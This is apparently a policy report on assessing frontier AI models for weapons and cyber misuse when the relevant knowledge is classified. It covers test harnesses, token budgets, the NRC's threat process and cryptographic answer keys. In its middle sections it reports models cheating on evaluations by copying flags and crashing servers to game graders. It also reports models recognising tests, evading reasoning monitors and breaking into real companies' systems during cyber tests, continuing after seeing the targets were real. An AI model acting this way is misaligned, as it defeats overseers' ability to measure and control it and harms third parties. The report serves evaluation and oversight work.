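A tester first needs a version of the model whose safeguards don't hide its abilities. If a model with refusal training and classifiers scores low, it may lack the ability being tested, or the safeguards may have prevented it from showing that ability. Turning off the classifiers solves only part of this problem, because the model can still refuse. In the cyber tests covered by Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without that training, which could score higher on any task that the ordinary model refuses.

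The tester also has to choose a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

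The gap was even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. Both harnesses carried forward the notes the model saved, but the adapted one also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. The adapted setup cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

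ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, but like a long cyberattack, it requires a model to remember what it has tried. If a government had set a threshold of 80% on a similar test, whether it judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have crossed that threshold would have depended entirely on the harness. A misuse assessor should normally use the higher score, because an attacker has a strong reason to look for the better setup.

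Computing power has a similar effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens a model could use on each task. With 2.5 million tokens, the leading models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model completed "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

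The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If ability doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would double about every three months at the higher one.

Testers used small token budgets because, before November 2025, models usually got stuck early and more tokens mostly meant a higher bill. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI testing company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of the institute's tasks required between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve.

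The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the researchers doubled the token budget. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. This 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5.4 points. At that rate, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

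Even so, the larger tests were affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of UK AISI's 95 narrow tasks would cost about $9,500. If an agency set the token limit too low for such tasks, the reason would more likely be that it didn't recognize the problem than that it lacked money. Costs rise steeply for longer tasks, though, and those that take a person a week can require billions of tokens.

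More computing power doesn't always improve a model's results. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model can't check a weapon design by building and testing the weapon, so testing with a small budget may underestimate its skill at weapon design less than its skill at hacking.

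### Catching models that cheat

Weak elicitation makes a model's score too low, but cheating can make it too high. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two kinds of cheating that the Commerce Department's testing center found in its own records. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer in a place it shouldn't have access to. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic grading without doing the intended task.

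CAISI gives examples of both. OpenAI's GPT-5 found an online walkthrough of a capture-the-flag challenge and copied the flag. In another test, models had to exploit a particular software flaw, and the grader checked for the effect on a server. Several models took the server down by overloading it instead of exploiting the flaw.

Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of attempts on the first benchmark and 4.8% on the second. Even errors this small can matter when scores are low. If a model scored 20% on the second benchmark and 4.8% of its attempts succeeded by cheating, its score without cheating would be 15.2%, and almost a quarter of its successes would come from cheating.

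An assessor shouldn't simply discard these attempts. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's server doesn't care whether the model used the intended flaw. Overloading the server is evidence of a dangerous ability, though not the one the test was meant to measure.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models tried to cheat much more often than CAISI counted them succeeding. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to figures The Decoder took from a chart in the paper. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and UK AISI suspects that differences in training explain much of the variation.

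Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. They did not always admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI therefore uses an automated monitor and has people read the records before it publishes a score. These checks take time, and they can't always make a test's results usable. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization.

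### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. It could refuse more often, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, or deliberately do badly, which would make its abilities look weaker.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. They weaken a common check, in which testers look through a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back, though they don't establish that the model hid any ability to help with weapons. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has urged NIST to support methods for dealing with models' awareness of being evaluated.

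One method is to change the clues a model sees and rerun the test. Anthropic did this with records of a Mythos 5 cyber test that had accidentally reached the real internet. Researchers restarted the model from chosen points and edited the evidence that the systems were real. When that evidence was clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

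Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state. An outside tester can repeat the edited-evidence experiment through an ordinary connection to the model, but needs much deeper access to examine its internal activity. A security clearance provides neither that access nor the training to interpret the results.

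These experiments have a limit that is hard to remove. When Anthropic tried newer models in a simulated version of the same test, the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results can't show what they would do in a real one.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic discovered the original accident because OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, from three separate incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

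Irregular had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had live internet access, while the instructions told Claude that it had none. The models were looking for flags in fictional company networks:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of data. It recognized that the company was real but continued.
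- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real, although in most of Anthropic's later reruns it kept going.

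The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of most test records, and only after the tests had run. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad runs among 141,006, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The July search also missed some records. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, and the company then scanned about 481 million records without finding another case as serious.

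Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them mainly an operational failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless in pursuing their task and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An agency that stopped at the first explanation might have cut off internet access without learning anything about the models.

Skilled government testers made a different mistake. In the July tests where agents targeted people on the live internet, UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools and work under realistic conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the institute accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Some instructions also misled the agents into concluding that no permitted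 solution existed. The institute's security team noticed suspicious traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour, but nobody had been monitoring the agents live.

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to normally cut off the internet, have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and confirm that each task has a solution. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a model may explain away a false claim. A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes outside its limits.

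Secrecy would make such lessons harder to share. If OpenAI's accident had happened in a classified test, Anthropic might not have known to look for a similar accident of its own.

### Who has these skills

Developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else. They also have far more engineers to spare than a typical testing body. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But its accidents show that even a developer with these resources can overlook a basic setting in a contractor's test.

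UK AISI has the strongest public record among government testers. It studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years and has released some of its testing software for others to use. The Commerce center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd credited the center's experts with becoming a "trusted resource" for American AI companies.

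The NSA's AI Security Center is harder to judge. The agency has expert hackers and uses advanced models, but it doesn't publish the center's staff numbers or test results. The frontier models section of the NSA website lists a joint statement from June on AI and cyber risk and a September advisory about Chinese companies copying American models. Neither describes a test of how dangerous a model is, though the agency may have done excellent work in secret.

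| Organization | How it gets models | Public evidence of testing skill |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Arrangements with developers | Very little, since it keeps results secret |
| Energy Department laboratories | Partnerships with developers | The NNSA's work on the nuclear classifier |
| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Assessments of Chinese models, research on cheating |
| UK AISI | Agreements with developers, sometimes with classifiers off | Detailed results for named models, studies of test methods, open software |
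| Developers | They build them | System cards, incident reports, studies of their models' internal workings |

The Energy Department's laboratories have an advantage in computing because they own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, including El Capitan and Venado. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Congress also gave the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science. That money is for building models, though, and a team skilled at training models to simulate materials may have no experience detecting when a model cheats.

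Other secret agencies have less computing power to spare. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a shortage of advanced chips was especially severe at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not set aside enough money for suitable facilities. They ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. UK AISI has used up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and expects more tokens would improve the results further. An agency short of chips might allow fewer tokens per attempt and so underestimate what the model can do.

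### Depending on the companies

All the government testers rely on developers for access to closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was one of them, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI, a civilian body. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have the model.

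The NSA's own access was fragile. Parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 in June, when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites an official who said the NSA's red teams were affected because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program.

That background helps explain why, in August, Tim Kosiba wanted access to "all the models". Defense One pointed out that access could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security tests. An agency that runs its own copy can keep its questions secret and continue testing if the company withdraws the service, neither of which it can reliably do when it uses the model through that service.

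President Trump tried to reduce this dependence in NSPM-11, a directive he signed on June 5. It requires agencies to buy from several suppliers and to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that national security staff depend on. If a company repeatedly violates the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, but they can grant waivers of up to a year for testing and other purposes.

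These rules might not have prevented the June disruption, which began with a decision by the administration, not Anthropic. They also apply to systems that agencies use in their work. A developer can still decline to hand over an unreleased model for a misuse assessment.

In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefense. He also argued that the Commerce Department should have a role. If both the intelligence agencies and Commerce had access, the NSA could ask secret questions while Commerce's civilian center looked for weaknesses in the setup.

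### Hiring and borrowing engineers

Agencies can bring in some of these skills from outside. In NSPM-11, the president told them to use special pay and hiring powers to recruit AI specialists, and to start creating a reserve of outside experts. He also ordered a plan for more secure computing, including an AI test range, within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120 days. The test range depends on Congress funding it.

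Companies have already lent staff to the government. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) notes that the report relied on anonymous sources and that nobody had confirmed whether the agency used Mythos in offensive operations. The engineers were apparently there to help the NSA use Mythos, which requires many of the same skills as testing it.

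Anthropic has announced a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department. It seeks to give the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers, and the work could affect all 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. These projects show that a company's models and staff can work close to the government's secrets. But their main purpose is scientific research, so they are only indirect evidence that the laboratories can assess misuse well.

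Borrowing engineers from a developer also creates a conflict of interest. They may know which harness would raise their model's score, but a higher score might delay the model's release. The agency could ask for the developer's best setup and then have engineers from a civilian institute or another company try to improve it. If they succeeded easily, the agency would know the developer's setup was weak.

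Using contractors creates different problems. Anthropic hired a specialist company and still ended up with live internet access that neither company knew about. More partners also give spies more places to attack, as CSIS warns about the laboratories. An agency therefore needs enough engineers of its own to check what others have built, even if it contracts out most of the work.

### Adding secrets to a skilled team, or skill to a secret agency

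In UK AISI's example, a model succeeds 30% of the time with a large budget and 5% with a small one. Suppose the danger threshold is 20%. A skilled civilian team uses the large budget, but its answer key wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten. It measures 27% and correctly judges the model dangerous. An agency with a perfect key and the small budget measures 5% and wrongly judges the model safe. The civilian team would make the same mistake only if its key rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

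Skill matters more in this example partly because the figures come from hacking, where a model can check its own progress and extra computing helps a lot. In nuclear weapons work, the model has fewer ways to check its work, and an uncleared tester may not know which steps to ask about, a problem that a larger budget can't fix.

For nuclear weapons, it is probably easier to bring machine learning engineers into the weapons laboratories than to share secrets outside them. Strict laws govern Restricted Data, but nothing comparable stops an engineer from getting a clearance and setting up a model inside a laboratory. The NNSA's work with Claude shows that this is possible. For most cyber and biological tests, it makes more sense to share secrets with skilled teams outside the agencies, because these teams already exist and need secret knowledge for only some of their decisions.

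An agency that adds machine learning skill has to keep adding it, because tests of AI models can quickly become outdated. A token limit that seemed generous in early 2025 was too low for the best models by the end of that year, whereas a measurement from an old weapons test can stay useful for decades. Half a dozen engineers on loan could set up one good test, but the agency would need them or similar engineers again for the next model.

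## Getting secret knowledge to assessors outside the agencies

A civilian body can in principle hold secrets if it gets clearances for some of its staff, builds secure rooms and follows the same rules as an intelligence agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent civilian agency that licenses American nuclear power plants, has worked this way since the late 1970s. If a body can't hold a secret, someone with access to it may still be able to give the body a usable conclusion, though some of the knowledge gets lost.

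### Cleared staff inside a civilian regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on other agencies to collect intelligence. According to its *Threat Assessment* page, last updated in 2020, NRC staff keep in routine contact with the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department. The staff review the threat for the commissioners every year and send warnings to selected plants.

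The staff turn what they read into a "design basis threat", a description of the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. This legally binding threat model covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. Plant owners receive the description without the intelligence reports behind it, and the public gets a vaguer version in the form of a regulation (NRC 2007).

The NRC revised the description in April 2003, after the September 11 attacks. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains how the staff decided what to include. They first dropped weapons and tactics that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each of the rest, they considered who had used it, where, how often and against what kind of target. They also allowed for terrorists finding it harder to prepare unnoticed in the United States than in a country with an insurgency.

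The agencies had very little intelligence about power plants in particular, so the staff based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells around the world. They decided against a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to get caught.

An AI testing center could use the same method. Its cleared staff would read the intelligence and write a description such as "three trained biologists with $200,000 and a year to work". Uncleared colleagues could then recruit similar volunteers for an uplift study without knowing which group the description came from. But they would also not know how good the evidence was. If the reports were consistent with anywhere from two to twelve people, specifying three would make the threat look much better understood than it was. The cleared staff could avoid this by giving a range.

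### What government auditors criticized

GAO called the NRC's process generally logical and well defined. It objected to what happened after the staff had analyzed the intelligence.

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties and collected comments while still studying the threat. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to several weapons in the draft and to the size of the vehicle bomb. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site, or $65 million to $455 million for all 65 sites. The staff removed some of the weapons and reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed.

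The commissioners, who head the agency, then made further changes.

| Part of the imagined attack | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | More than before, within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Larger than before, but smaller than in the draft the industry saw | Accepted |
| Weapons | A longer list than before, without some that the industry opposed | Removed two more |
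| Weight each attacker carries | A maximum based on staff experience | Lowered it |
| Help from an employee | Possible, including violent help | Kept it, but let plants reduce the likelihood by screening staff |

The staff had strong evidence for the two weapons the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commission's summary of its decision gave no reason for leaving them out. One commissioner wrote that such weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States", whom the rules don't require plants to defend against. Another accepted the evidence but asked whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope with them.

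NRC officials told GAO that the staff's changes came from further analysis, not the industry's objections. The auditors noted that the intelligence had not changed. They accepted that the commissioners could consider cost and practicality, but wanted them to write down their criteria. They also recommended that a different office deal with the industry. The NRC replied that it had combined threat analysis and dealing with the industry in 2003 only to save time after September 11, and had since gone back to analyzing the threat first.

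In an AI assessment, the equivalent mistake would be to let a developer comment on the description of the attacker before the cleared staff had finished it. The developer might argue that testing with trained biologists is too expensive, and the staff might then decide that novices are the main threat. Uncleared testers who received only the final description could not tell whether the staff had based it on intelligence or on the cost of testing.

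GAO could tell because its auditors read the restricted documents and compared the drafts with the final version. They also compared the NRC's list with the Energy Department's, which was based on similar intelligence, covered comparable sites and included weapons that the NRC left out. GAO put the sensitive details in a classified version of its report and published the rest.

The NRC's exercises could not have detected the problem. In a "force-on-force" inspection, a trained team carries out mock attacks on a plant, usually three in three days, with the number of attackers and the weapons given in the official description. These exercises help find weak defenses. At one site, some attackers got into the protected area in all three, and the owner spent $37 million on improvements before a second inspection. But a plant can pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to a weapon missing from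 the description. Similarly, an uplift study with novices can't show that the real attackers are experts.

### Testing alongside the agencies

A civilian center can also invite people from the security agencies to help it test a model. They bring the classified knowledge, and the center provides the model and the engineers who know how to get its best performance.

This is the idea behind the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that the AI Safety Institute founded in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the group's first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to contribute expertise and equipment, develop tests together and red team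 jointly. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear weapons, which the Commerce center's charter does not mention.

The center's agreements of May 5, 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made this cooperation easier. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Developers often supply models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov reported that the models would undergo such tests, but NIST's wording establishes only that the agreements allow them.

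In a joint test, a weapons scientist could ask a secret question on a secure network and judge the answer immediately. An engineer from the center could sit beside her and notice if the model ran out of tokens or lost its notes. The engineer would also need a clearance, which for a nuclear question would have to cover Restricted Data. A taskforce member without the necessary clearance, such as a biologist from the National Institutes of Health, might have to leave the room.

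When the test ends, the scientist goes back to her laboratory, and the center may keep only a short summary. If she isn't available for the next model, the center has to start again. The arrangement can also fail without anyone noticing, because agencies may send people to meetings without contributing any questions. The center could check for this by writing its verdict before it hears from the agencies and recording whether their input changed it. If no verdict changed in ten tests, either the secrets made no difference to those verdicts or the agencies withheld them. A cleared reviewer could look at a few of the tests to find out which.

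A House bill would explicitly authorize the center to do classified work. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft dated June 22, would establish the center by law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center could make voluntary agreements with developers for "classified or unclassified evaluations" of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, but the draft would not require those departments and agencies to share anything.

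The draft would authorize $20 million a year and let the center hire up to 15 specialists on special pay. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the center's current budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Under the draft, the center could publish information from a developer only with that developer's consent, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer. A test result could therefore stay private even if it contained no classified facts.

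### Cleared scientists from outside government

Governments also give clearances to scientists who work elsewhere and ask them to review secret questions part-time.

The best-known American group is JASON, a panel of independent scientists whose clients have included the NNSA and the CIA. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON's members choose their own colleagues, so officials can't fill the panel with political allies. Most of the panel's reports are classified or otherwise restricted.

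The JASON panel nearly lost its funding in 2019, when the Pentagon's research office refused to renew its contract. The office offered to pay for a single study instead, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, other agencies had commissioned their own studies through the old contract. The NNSA took over temporarily, and Congress told the Pentagon to keep consulting the panel. The Pentagon then requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million. An AI assessor who depended on such a panel could lose access to it because of a contract dispute in another department.

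For biology, the intelligence agencies set up the Biological Sciences Experts Group. *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* (Aftergood, 2010) described plans for 12 scientists from outside government, supported by a larger network. They would help the agencies design experiments and interpret results, but would not write intelligence reports. Almost everything else about the group was classified, including its official membership. According to *ODNI Advisors on Bio Sciences Keep Low Profile* (Aftergood, 2010), the intelligence director's office answered a records request by saying it could not disclose any facts about what the group had done.

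Such a group may improve the agencies' own judgments, but it does little for a civilian tester, because the agencies take in outside knowledge without sharing what they learn. This can happen even when no secrets are involved. Brickley reported in *CIA openness report to be classified?* that the CIA met leading microbiologists for an unclassified discussion of scientific openness and then announced that its report on the meeting would be classified. The agency may have changed its mind after the scientists complained.

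A cleared liaison instead reads the secret files and passes usable conclusions to people who aren't allowed to see them. The National Counterproliferation Center, which also ran the biology group, hired a handful of scientists to connect the intelligence agencies with researchers. One was Lawrence Kerr, who has a doctorate in cell biology, according to vLex's *Intelligence agencies reach out to scientists to Counter terror weapon*. The agencies had thousands of people working on weapons of mass destruction, but few experts in the underlying sciences.

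If a civilian team proposed four harmless stand-ins for a dangerous laboratory task, for example, a liaison could recommend the closest one, or recommend two to avoid hinting at the real obstacle. The team would have to trust one person's reading of the files, so it would help to have a second liaison choose separately. If each liaison picked one of the four stand-ins at random, they would agree a quarter of the time, so the team would need several such choices to distinguish real agreement from chance.

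Outside scientists who have read secret files have to be more careful when they talk about related work in public, and some of the best may decline access for that reason. The agencies have also put little money into consulting outside experts. In 2008 the Director of National Intelligence told analysts to use outside expertise, but *Analytic Outreach for Intelligence* (Vogel and Knight, 2014) quotes one analyst who called the directive "pretty much an unfunded mandate". Getting clearances for the experts was another obstacle.

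Vogel and Knight tried an open alternative in London in September 2012, with a workshop for current and former intelligence staff, officials and academics. They wanted to challenge the belief that methods for judging biological threats can be discussed only in highly classified settings. One session compared two accounts of biotechnology. In the first, powerful techniques spread quickly and attackers readily adopt them. In the second, based on decades of case studies, a successful commercial innovation typically takes 35 years to mature. An analyst who switched from the first account to the second would lower many estimates of the threat without learning any secrets.

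Vogel has also suggested a permanent forum in which a mediator would help scientists and analysts find the weak points in each other's arguments. In the bird flu dispute, a clearance would not have removed analysts' doubts about the scientific board's expertise, which she attributed in International Security to accusations of bias.

The newest proposal, made in October 2026 by Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists, would bring federally funded research and development centers into the classified cyber benchmark. These are outside organizations that do long-term work for government agencies. Her candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE, already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. The centers would check the NSA's evaluation standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision on each model.

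Liu argues that these centers would be independent because they don't rely on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a given model gets the label. But they rely on government money, and under her plan the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, would choose them. An assessor might be reluctant to tell an important client that its secret test was badly designed. Congress could reduce this risk by having assessors send their criticisms to cleared auditors as well as to the agency.

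### When the agency returns only a verdict

An agency can also run the whole test itself and tell outsiders only the result. The secrets stay inside the agency, the developer needs no clearances, and the civilian body can act on the result immediately. The agency may also be able to offer practical help, as the NNSA did with its indicator list for Anthropic.

A verdict without details is hard to use, though. If an agency reports "serious concern" about a model's knowledge of chemistry, the developer doesn't know whether to block a few topics or delay the release. A verdict of "no concern" could mean that the model is weak, that its safeguards worked, or that the testers gave it too few tokens. The civilian body can ask for details that are rarely secret, such as the model version, the token limit and whether the safeguards were on. A low token limit alone would be a reason to distrust a verdict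 of "no concern".

The civilian body could also check whether the agency's verdicts are consistent by submitting some models twice under different names. Suppose it submits five such pairs. If the agency passed half of all models at random, the verdicts would match in all five pairs only about 3% of the time. If it passed 90% at random, they would all match about 37% of the time, so the body should include some models that are likely to fail.

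Matching verdicts would show only that the agency is consistent, since an agency with the same mistake in its answer key every time would also produce them. The civilian body could look for that kind of error by comparing the verdicts with the results of open tests. If the agency passed a model that did much better on every open test than one it had failed, someone with a security clearance should find out why. There might be a good secret reason, or the agency might have set up the stronger model badly.

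### Hashed answer keys

Cryptography might let a tester use an answer key without reading it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code, called a hash, and if the function is good, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash. An agency could publish the hashes of the correct answers. A civilian tester would hash each of the model's answers the same way and mark it correct if its hash matched the published one for that question.

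This works only when there are too many possible answers to guess. If a question has four options, anyone can hash all four and see which one matches. A secret number with three significant digits is hardly safer, because anyone who knows its order of magnitude has only 900 possibilities to try. Even with a deliberately slow hash function that takes a second per attempt, they could try them all in 15 minutes. The published hash would then confirm the right one, and the Energy Department's no-comment policy is meant to prevent that kind of confirmation.

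Hashes also require an exact match. A model would get no credit for writing "about 40" instead of "40", or for giving a correct explanation in unexpected words. Hashed keys work much better for capture-the-flag exercises than for questions about weapons, because the flag can be a long random string.

Agencies could use a hash more safely to prove that they had not changed a test's answer key. Before the test, the agency would combine the whole key with a long random number, hash the combination and publish the hash. Afterward, a cleared auditor could repeat the calculation to confirm that the agency had used the same key. Outsiders could not work out the key by guessing, because the random number would remain secret. The auditor would still have to judge whether the answers were correct.

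### Secure computation

Secure computation lets people compute a result from their combined data without showing that data to each other. In an AI test, the developer wants to keep its model private and the agency wants to keep its questions private. Ideally, both would learn only the score.

The Commerce center began research on this in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for secure computation between organizations. They plan to study how to test AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, and NIST gives national security as one possible reason. The agreement is for research, so it doesn't show that any agency has run a secret weapons test this way. In 2020, JASON studied a civilian use of secure computation, for the Census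 Bureau's business data.

The technology could let a developer and an agency rely somewhat less on trusting each other. But if nobody can read the model's full answers, nobody can notice that it cheated or that an answer better than the one in the key was marked wrong. The agency would also have to agree to let its questions leave its secure network in protected form. One compromise would be to let a cleared person read a random sample of the answers.

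### How much a score gives away

Even a perfectly sealed test reveals some information through its results. A single yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, the unit of information in information theory.

Suppose a secret answer key covers 100 true-or-false questions, and the developer can see the questions and its model's answers but not the key. If the agency marks each answer right or wrong, the developer learns up to 100 bits, which is the whole key. If the agency gives only a total, there are 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, so a run reveals at most

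log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits.

| What the agency reports | Possible results | Most bits per run | Fewest runs that could reveal the whole key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| One of four bands | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| Total score | 101 | 6.7 | 16 |
| A mark for each answer | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 1 |

The last column is a lower limit, and a real attempt with total scores would take more than 16 runs. In one simple method, which takes 100 runs, the developer submits a full set of answers, then changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score goes up or down. After changing 99 answers, the developer can work out the last one from the original total. An agency that allowed only five runs would reveal at most about 33 bits with total scores and 10 bits with bands.

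These limits are averages over all possible results, and an unusual result can reveal more. A score of 100 would confirm every answer. Someone who was guessing would almost never get that score, but a strong model might come close. The agency could protect the key by reporting every score over 90 as "above 90".

Counting bits also treats all secrets as equally important, though one question might concern a widely suspected fact and another the step that has stopped every amateur. The agency should therefore leave its most sensitive questions out of any test whose results it shares, or keep the questions secret as well as the answers. A developer that never sees the questions can learn little about the answer key, even if it receives a mark for each question, but it also can't tell the agency that a question was badly written.

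### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI obtains security knowledge through partnerships and hiring. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, the government said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory (Dstl), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the wider national security community. Another partner is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which began with £8.22 million of government money. Sims lists GCHQ, Dstl, the NCSC and UK AISI among the laboratory's contributors.

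UK AISI lists Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, as its interim director, and its advisory board includes leaders from national security. Someone with that background knows which office to call and which questions to ask, even if he can't explain his reasons to uncleared colleagues. AISI says it has also published joint work with the NCSC on using AI for cyber defense. The institute helps the agencies too, since British intelligence said it got access to Mythos through AISI.

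These links are formally stronger than those of most civilian testers, but the public can't see how much secret knowledge passes through them. Parliament learned who the partners were but not what each would share. A published test that changed after advice from Dstl or the NCSC would be one sign that the exchange works, even if the reason for the change had to stay secret.

The European Union has less secret knowledge to draw on, because its member states control their own intelligence services and the EU itself has no nuclear weapons laboratory. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model, so the office needs evidence about weapons, and it has hired outside specialists to produce it.

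In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the European Commission asked contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and to provide new evaluation tools that would be "private to the Commission". It divided the work into six contracts, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and another for cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announced that a group led by FAR.AI had won the CBRN contract. The group will provide threat models and benchmarks and assess leading models.

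The Commission is therefore paying contractors for confidential knowledge instead of waiting for member states to share theirs. This should work reasonably well for the early stages of a biological attack, because many experts on those stages have no clearances. It is less useful for nuclear weapons, because contractors would face the same gaps in the open literature as OpenAI's outside experts did. A European government with nuclear weapons could fill some of those gaps by sending a liaison to the workshops.

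The EU's verdicts can be compared with American and British ones, but agreement between the American and European tests may be weaker evidence than it looks. SecureBio, the group member that will develop the biological tests, had already won a contract for similar work from the Commerce Department's center (SecureBio 2026). If the same people write both sets of tests, both may contain the same mistakes.
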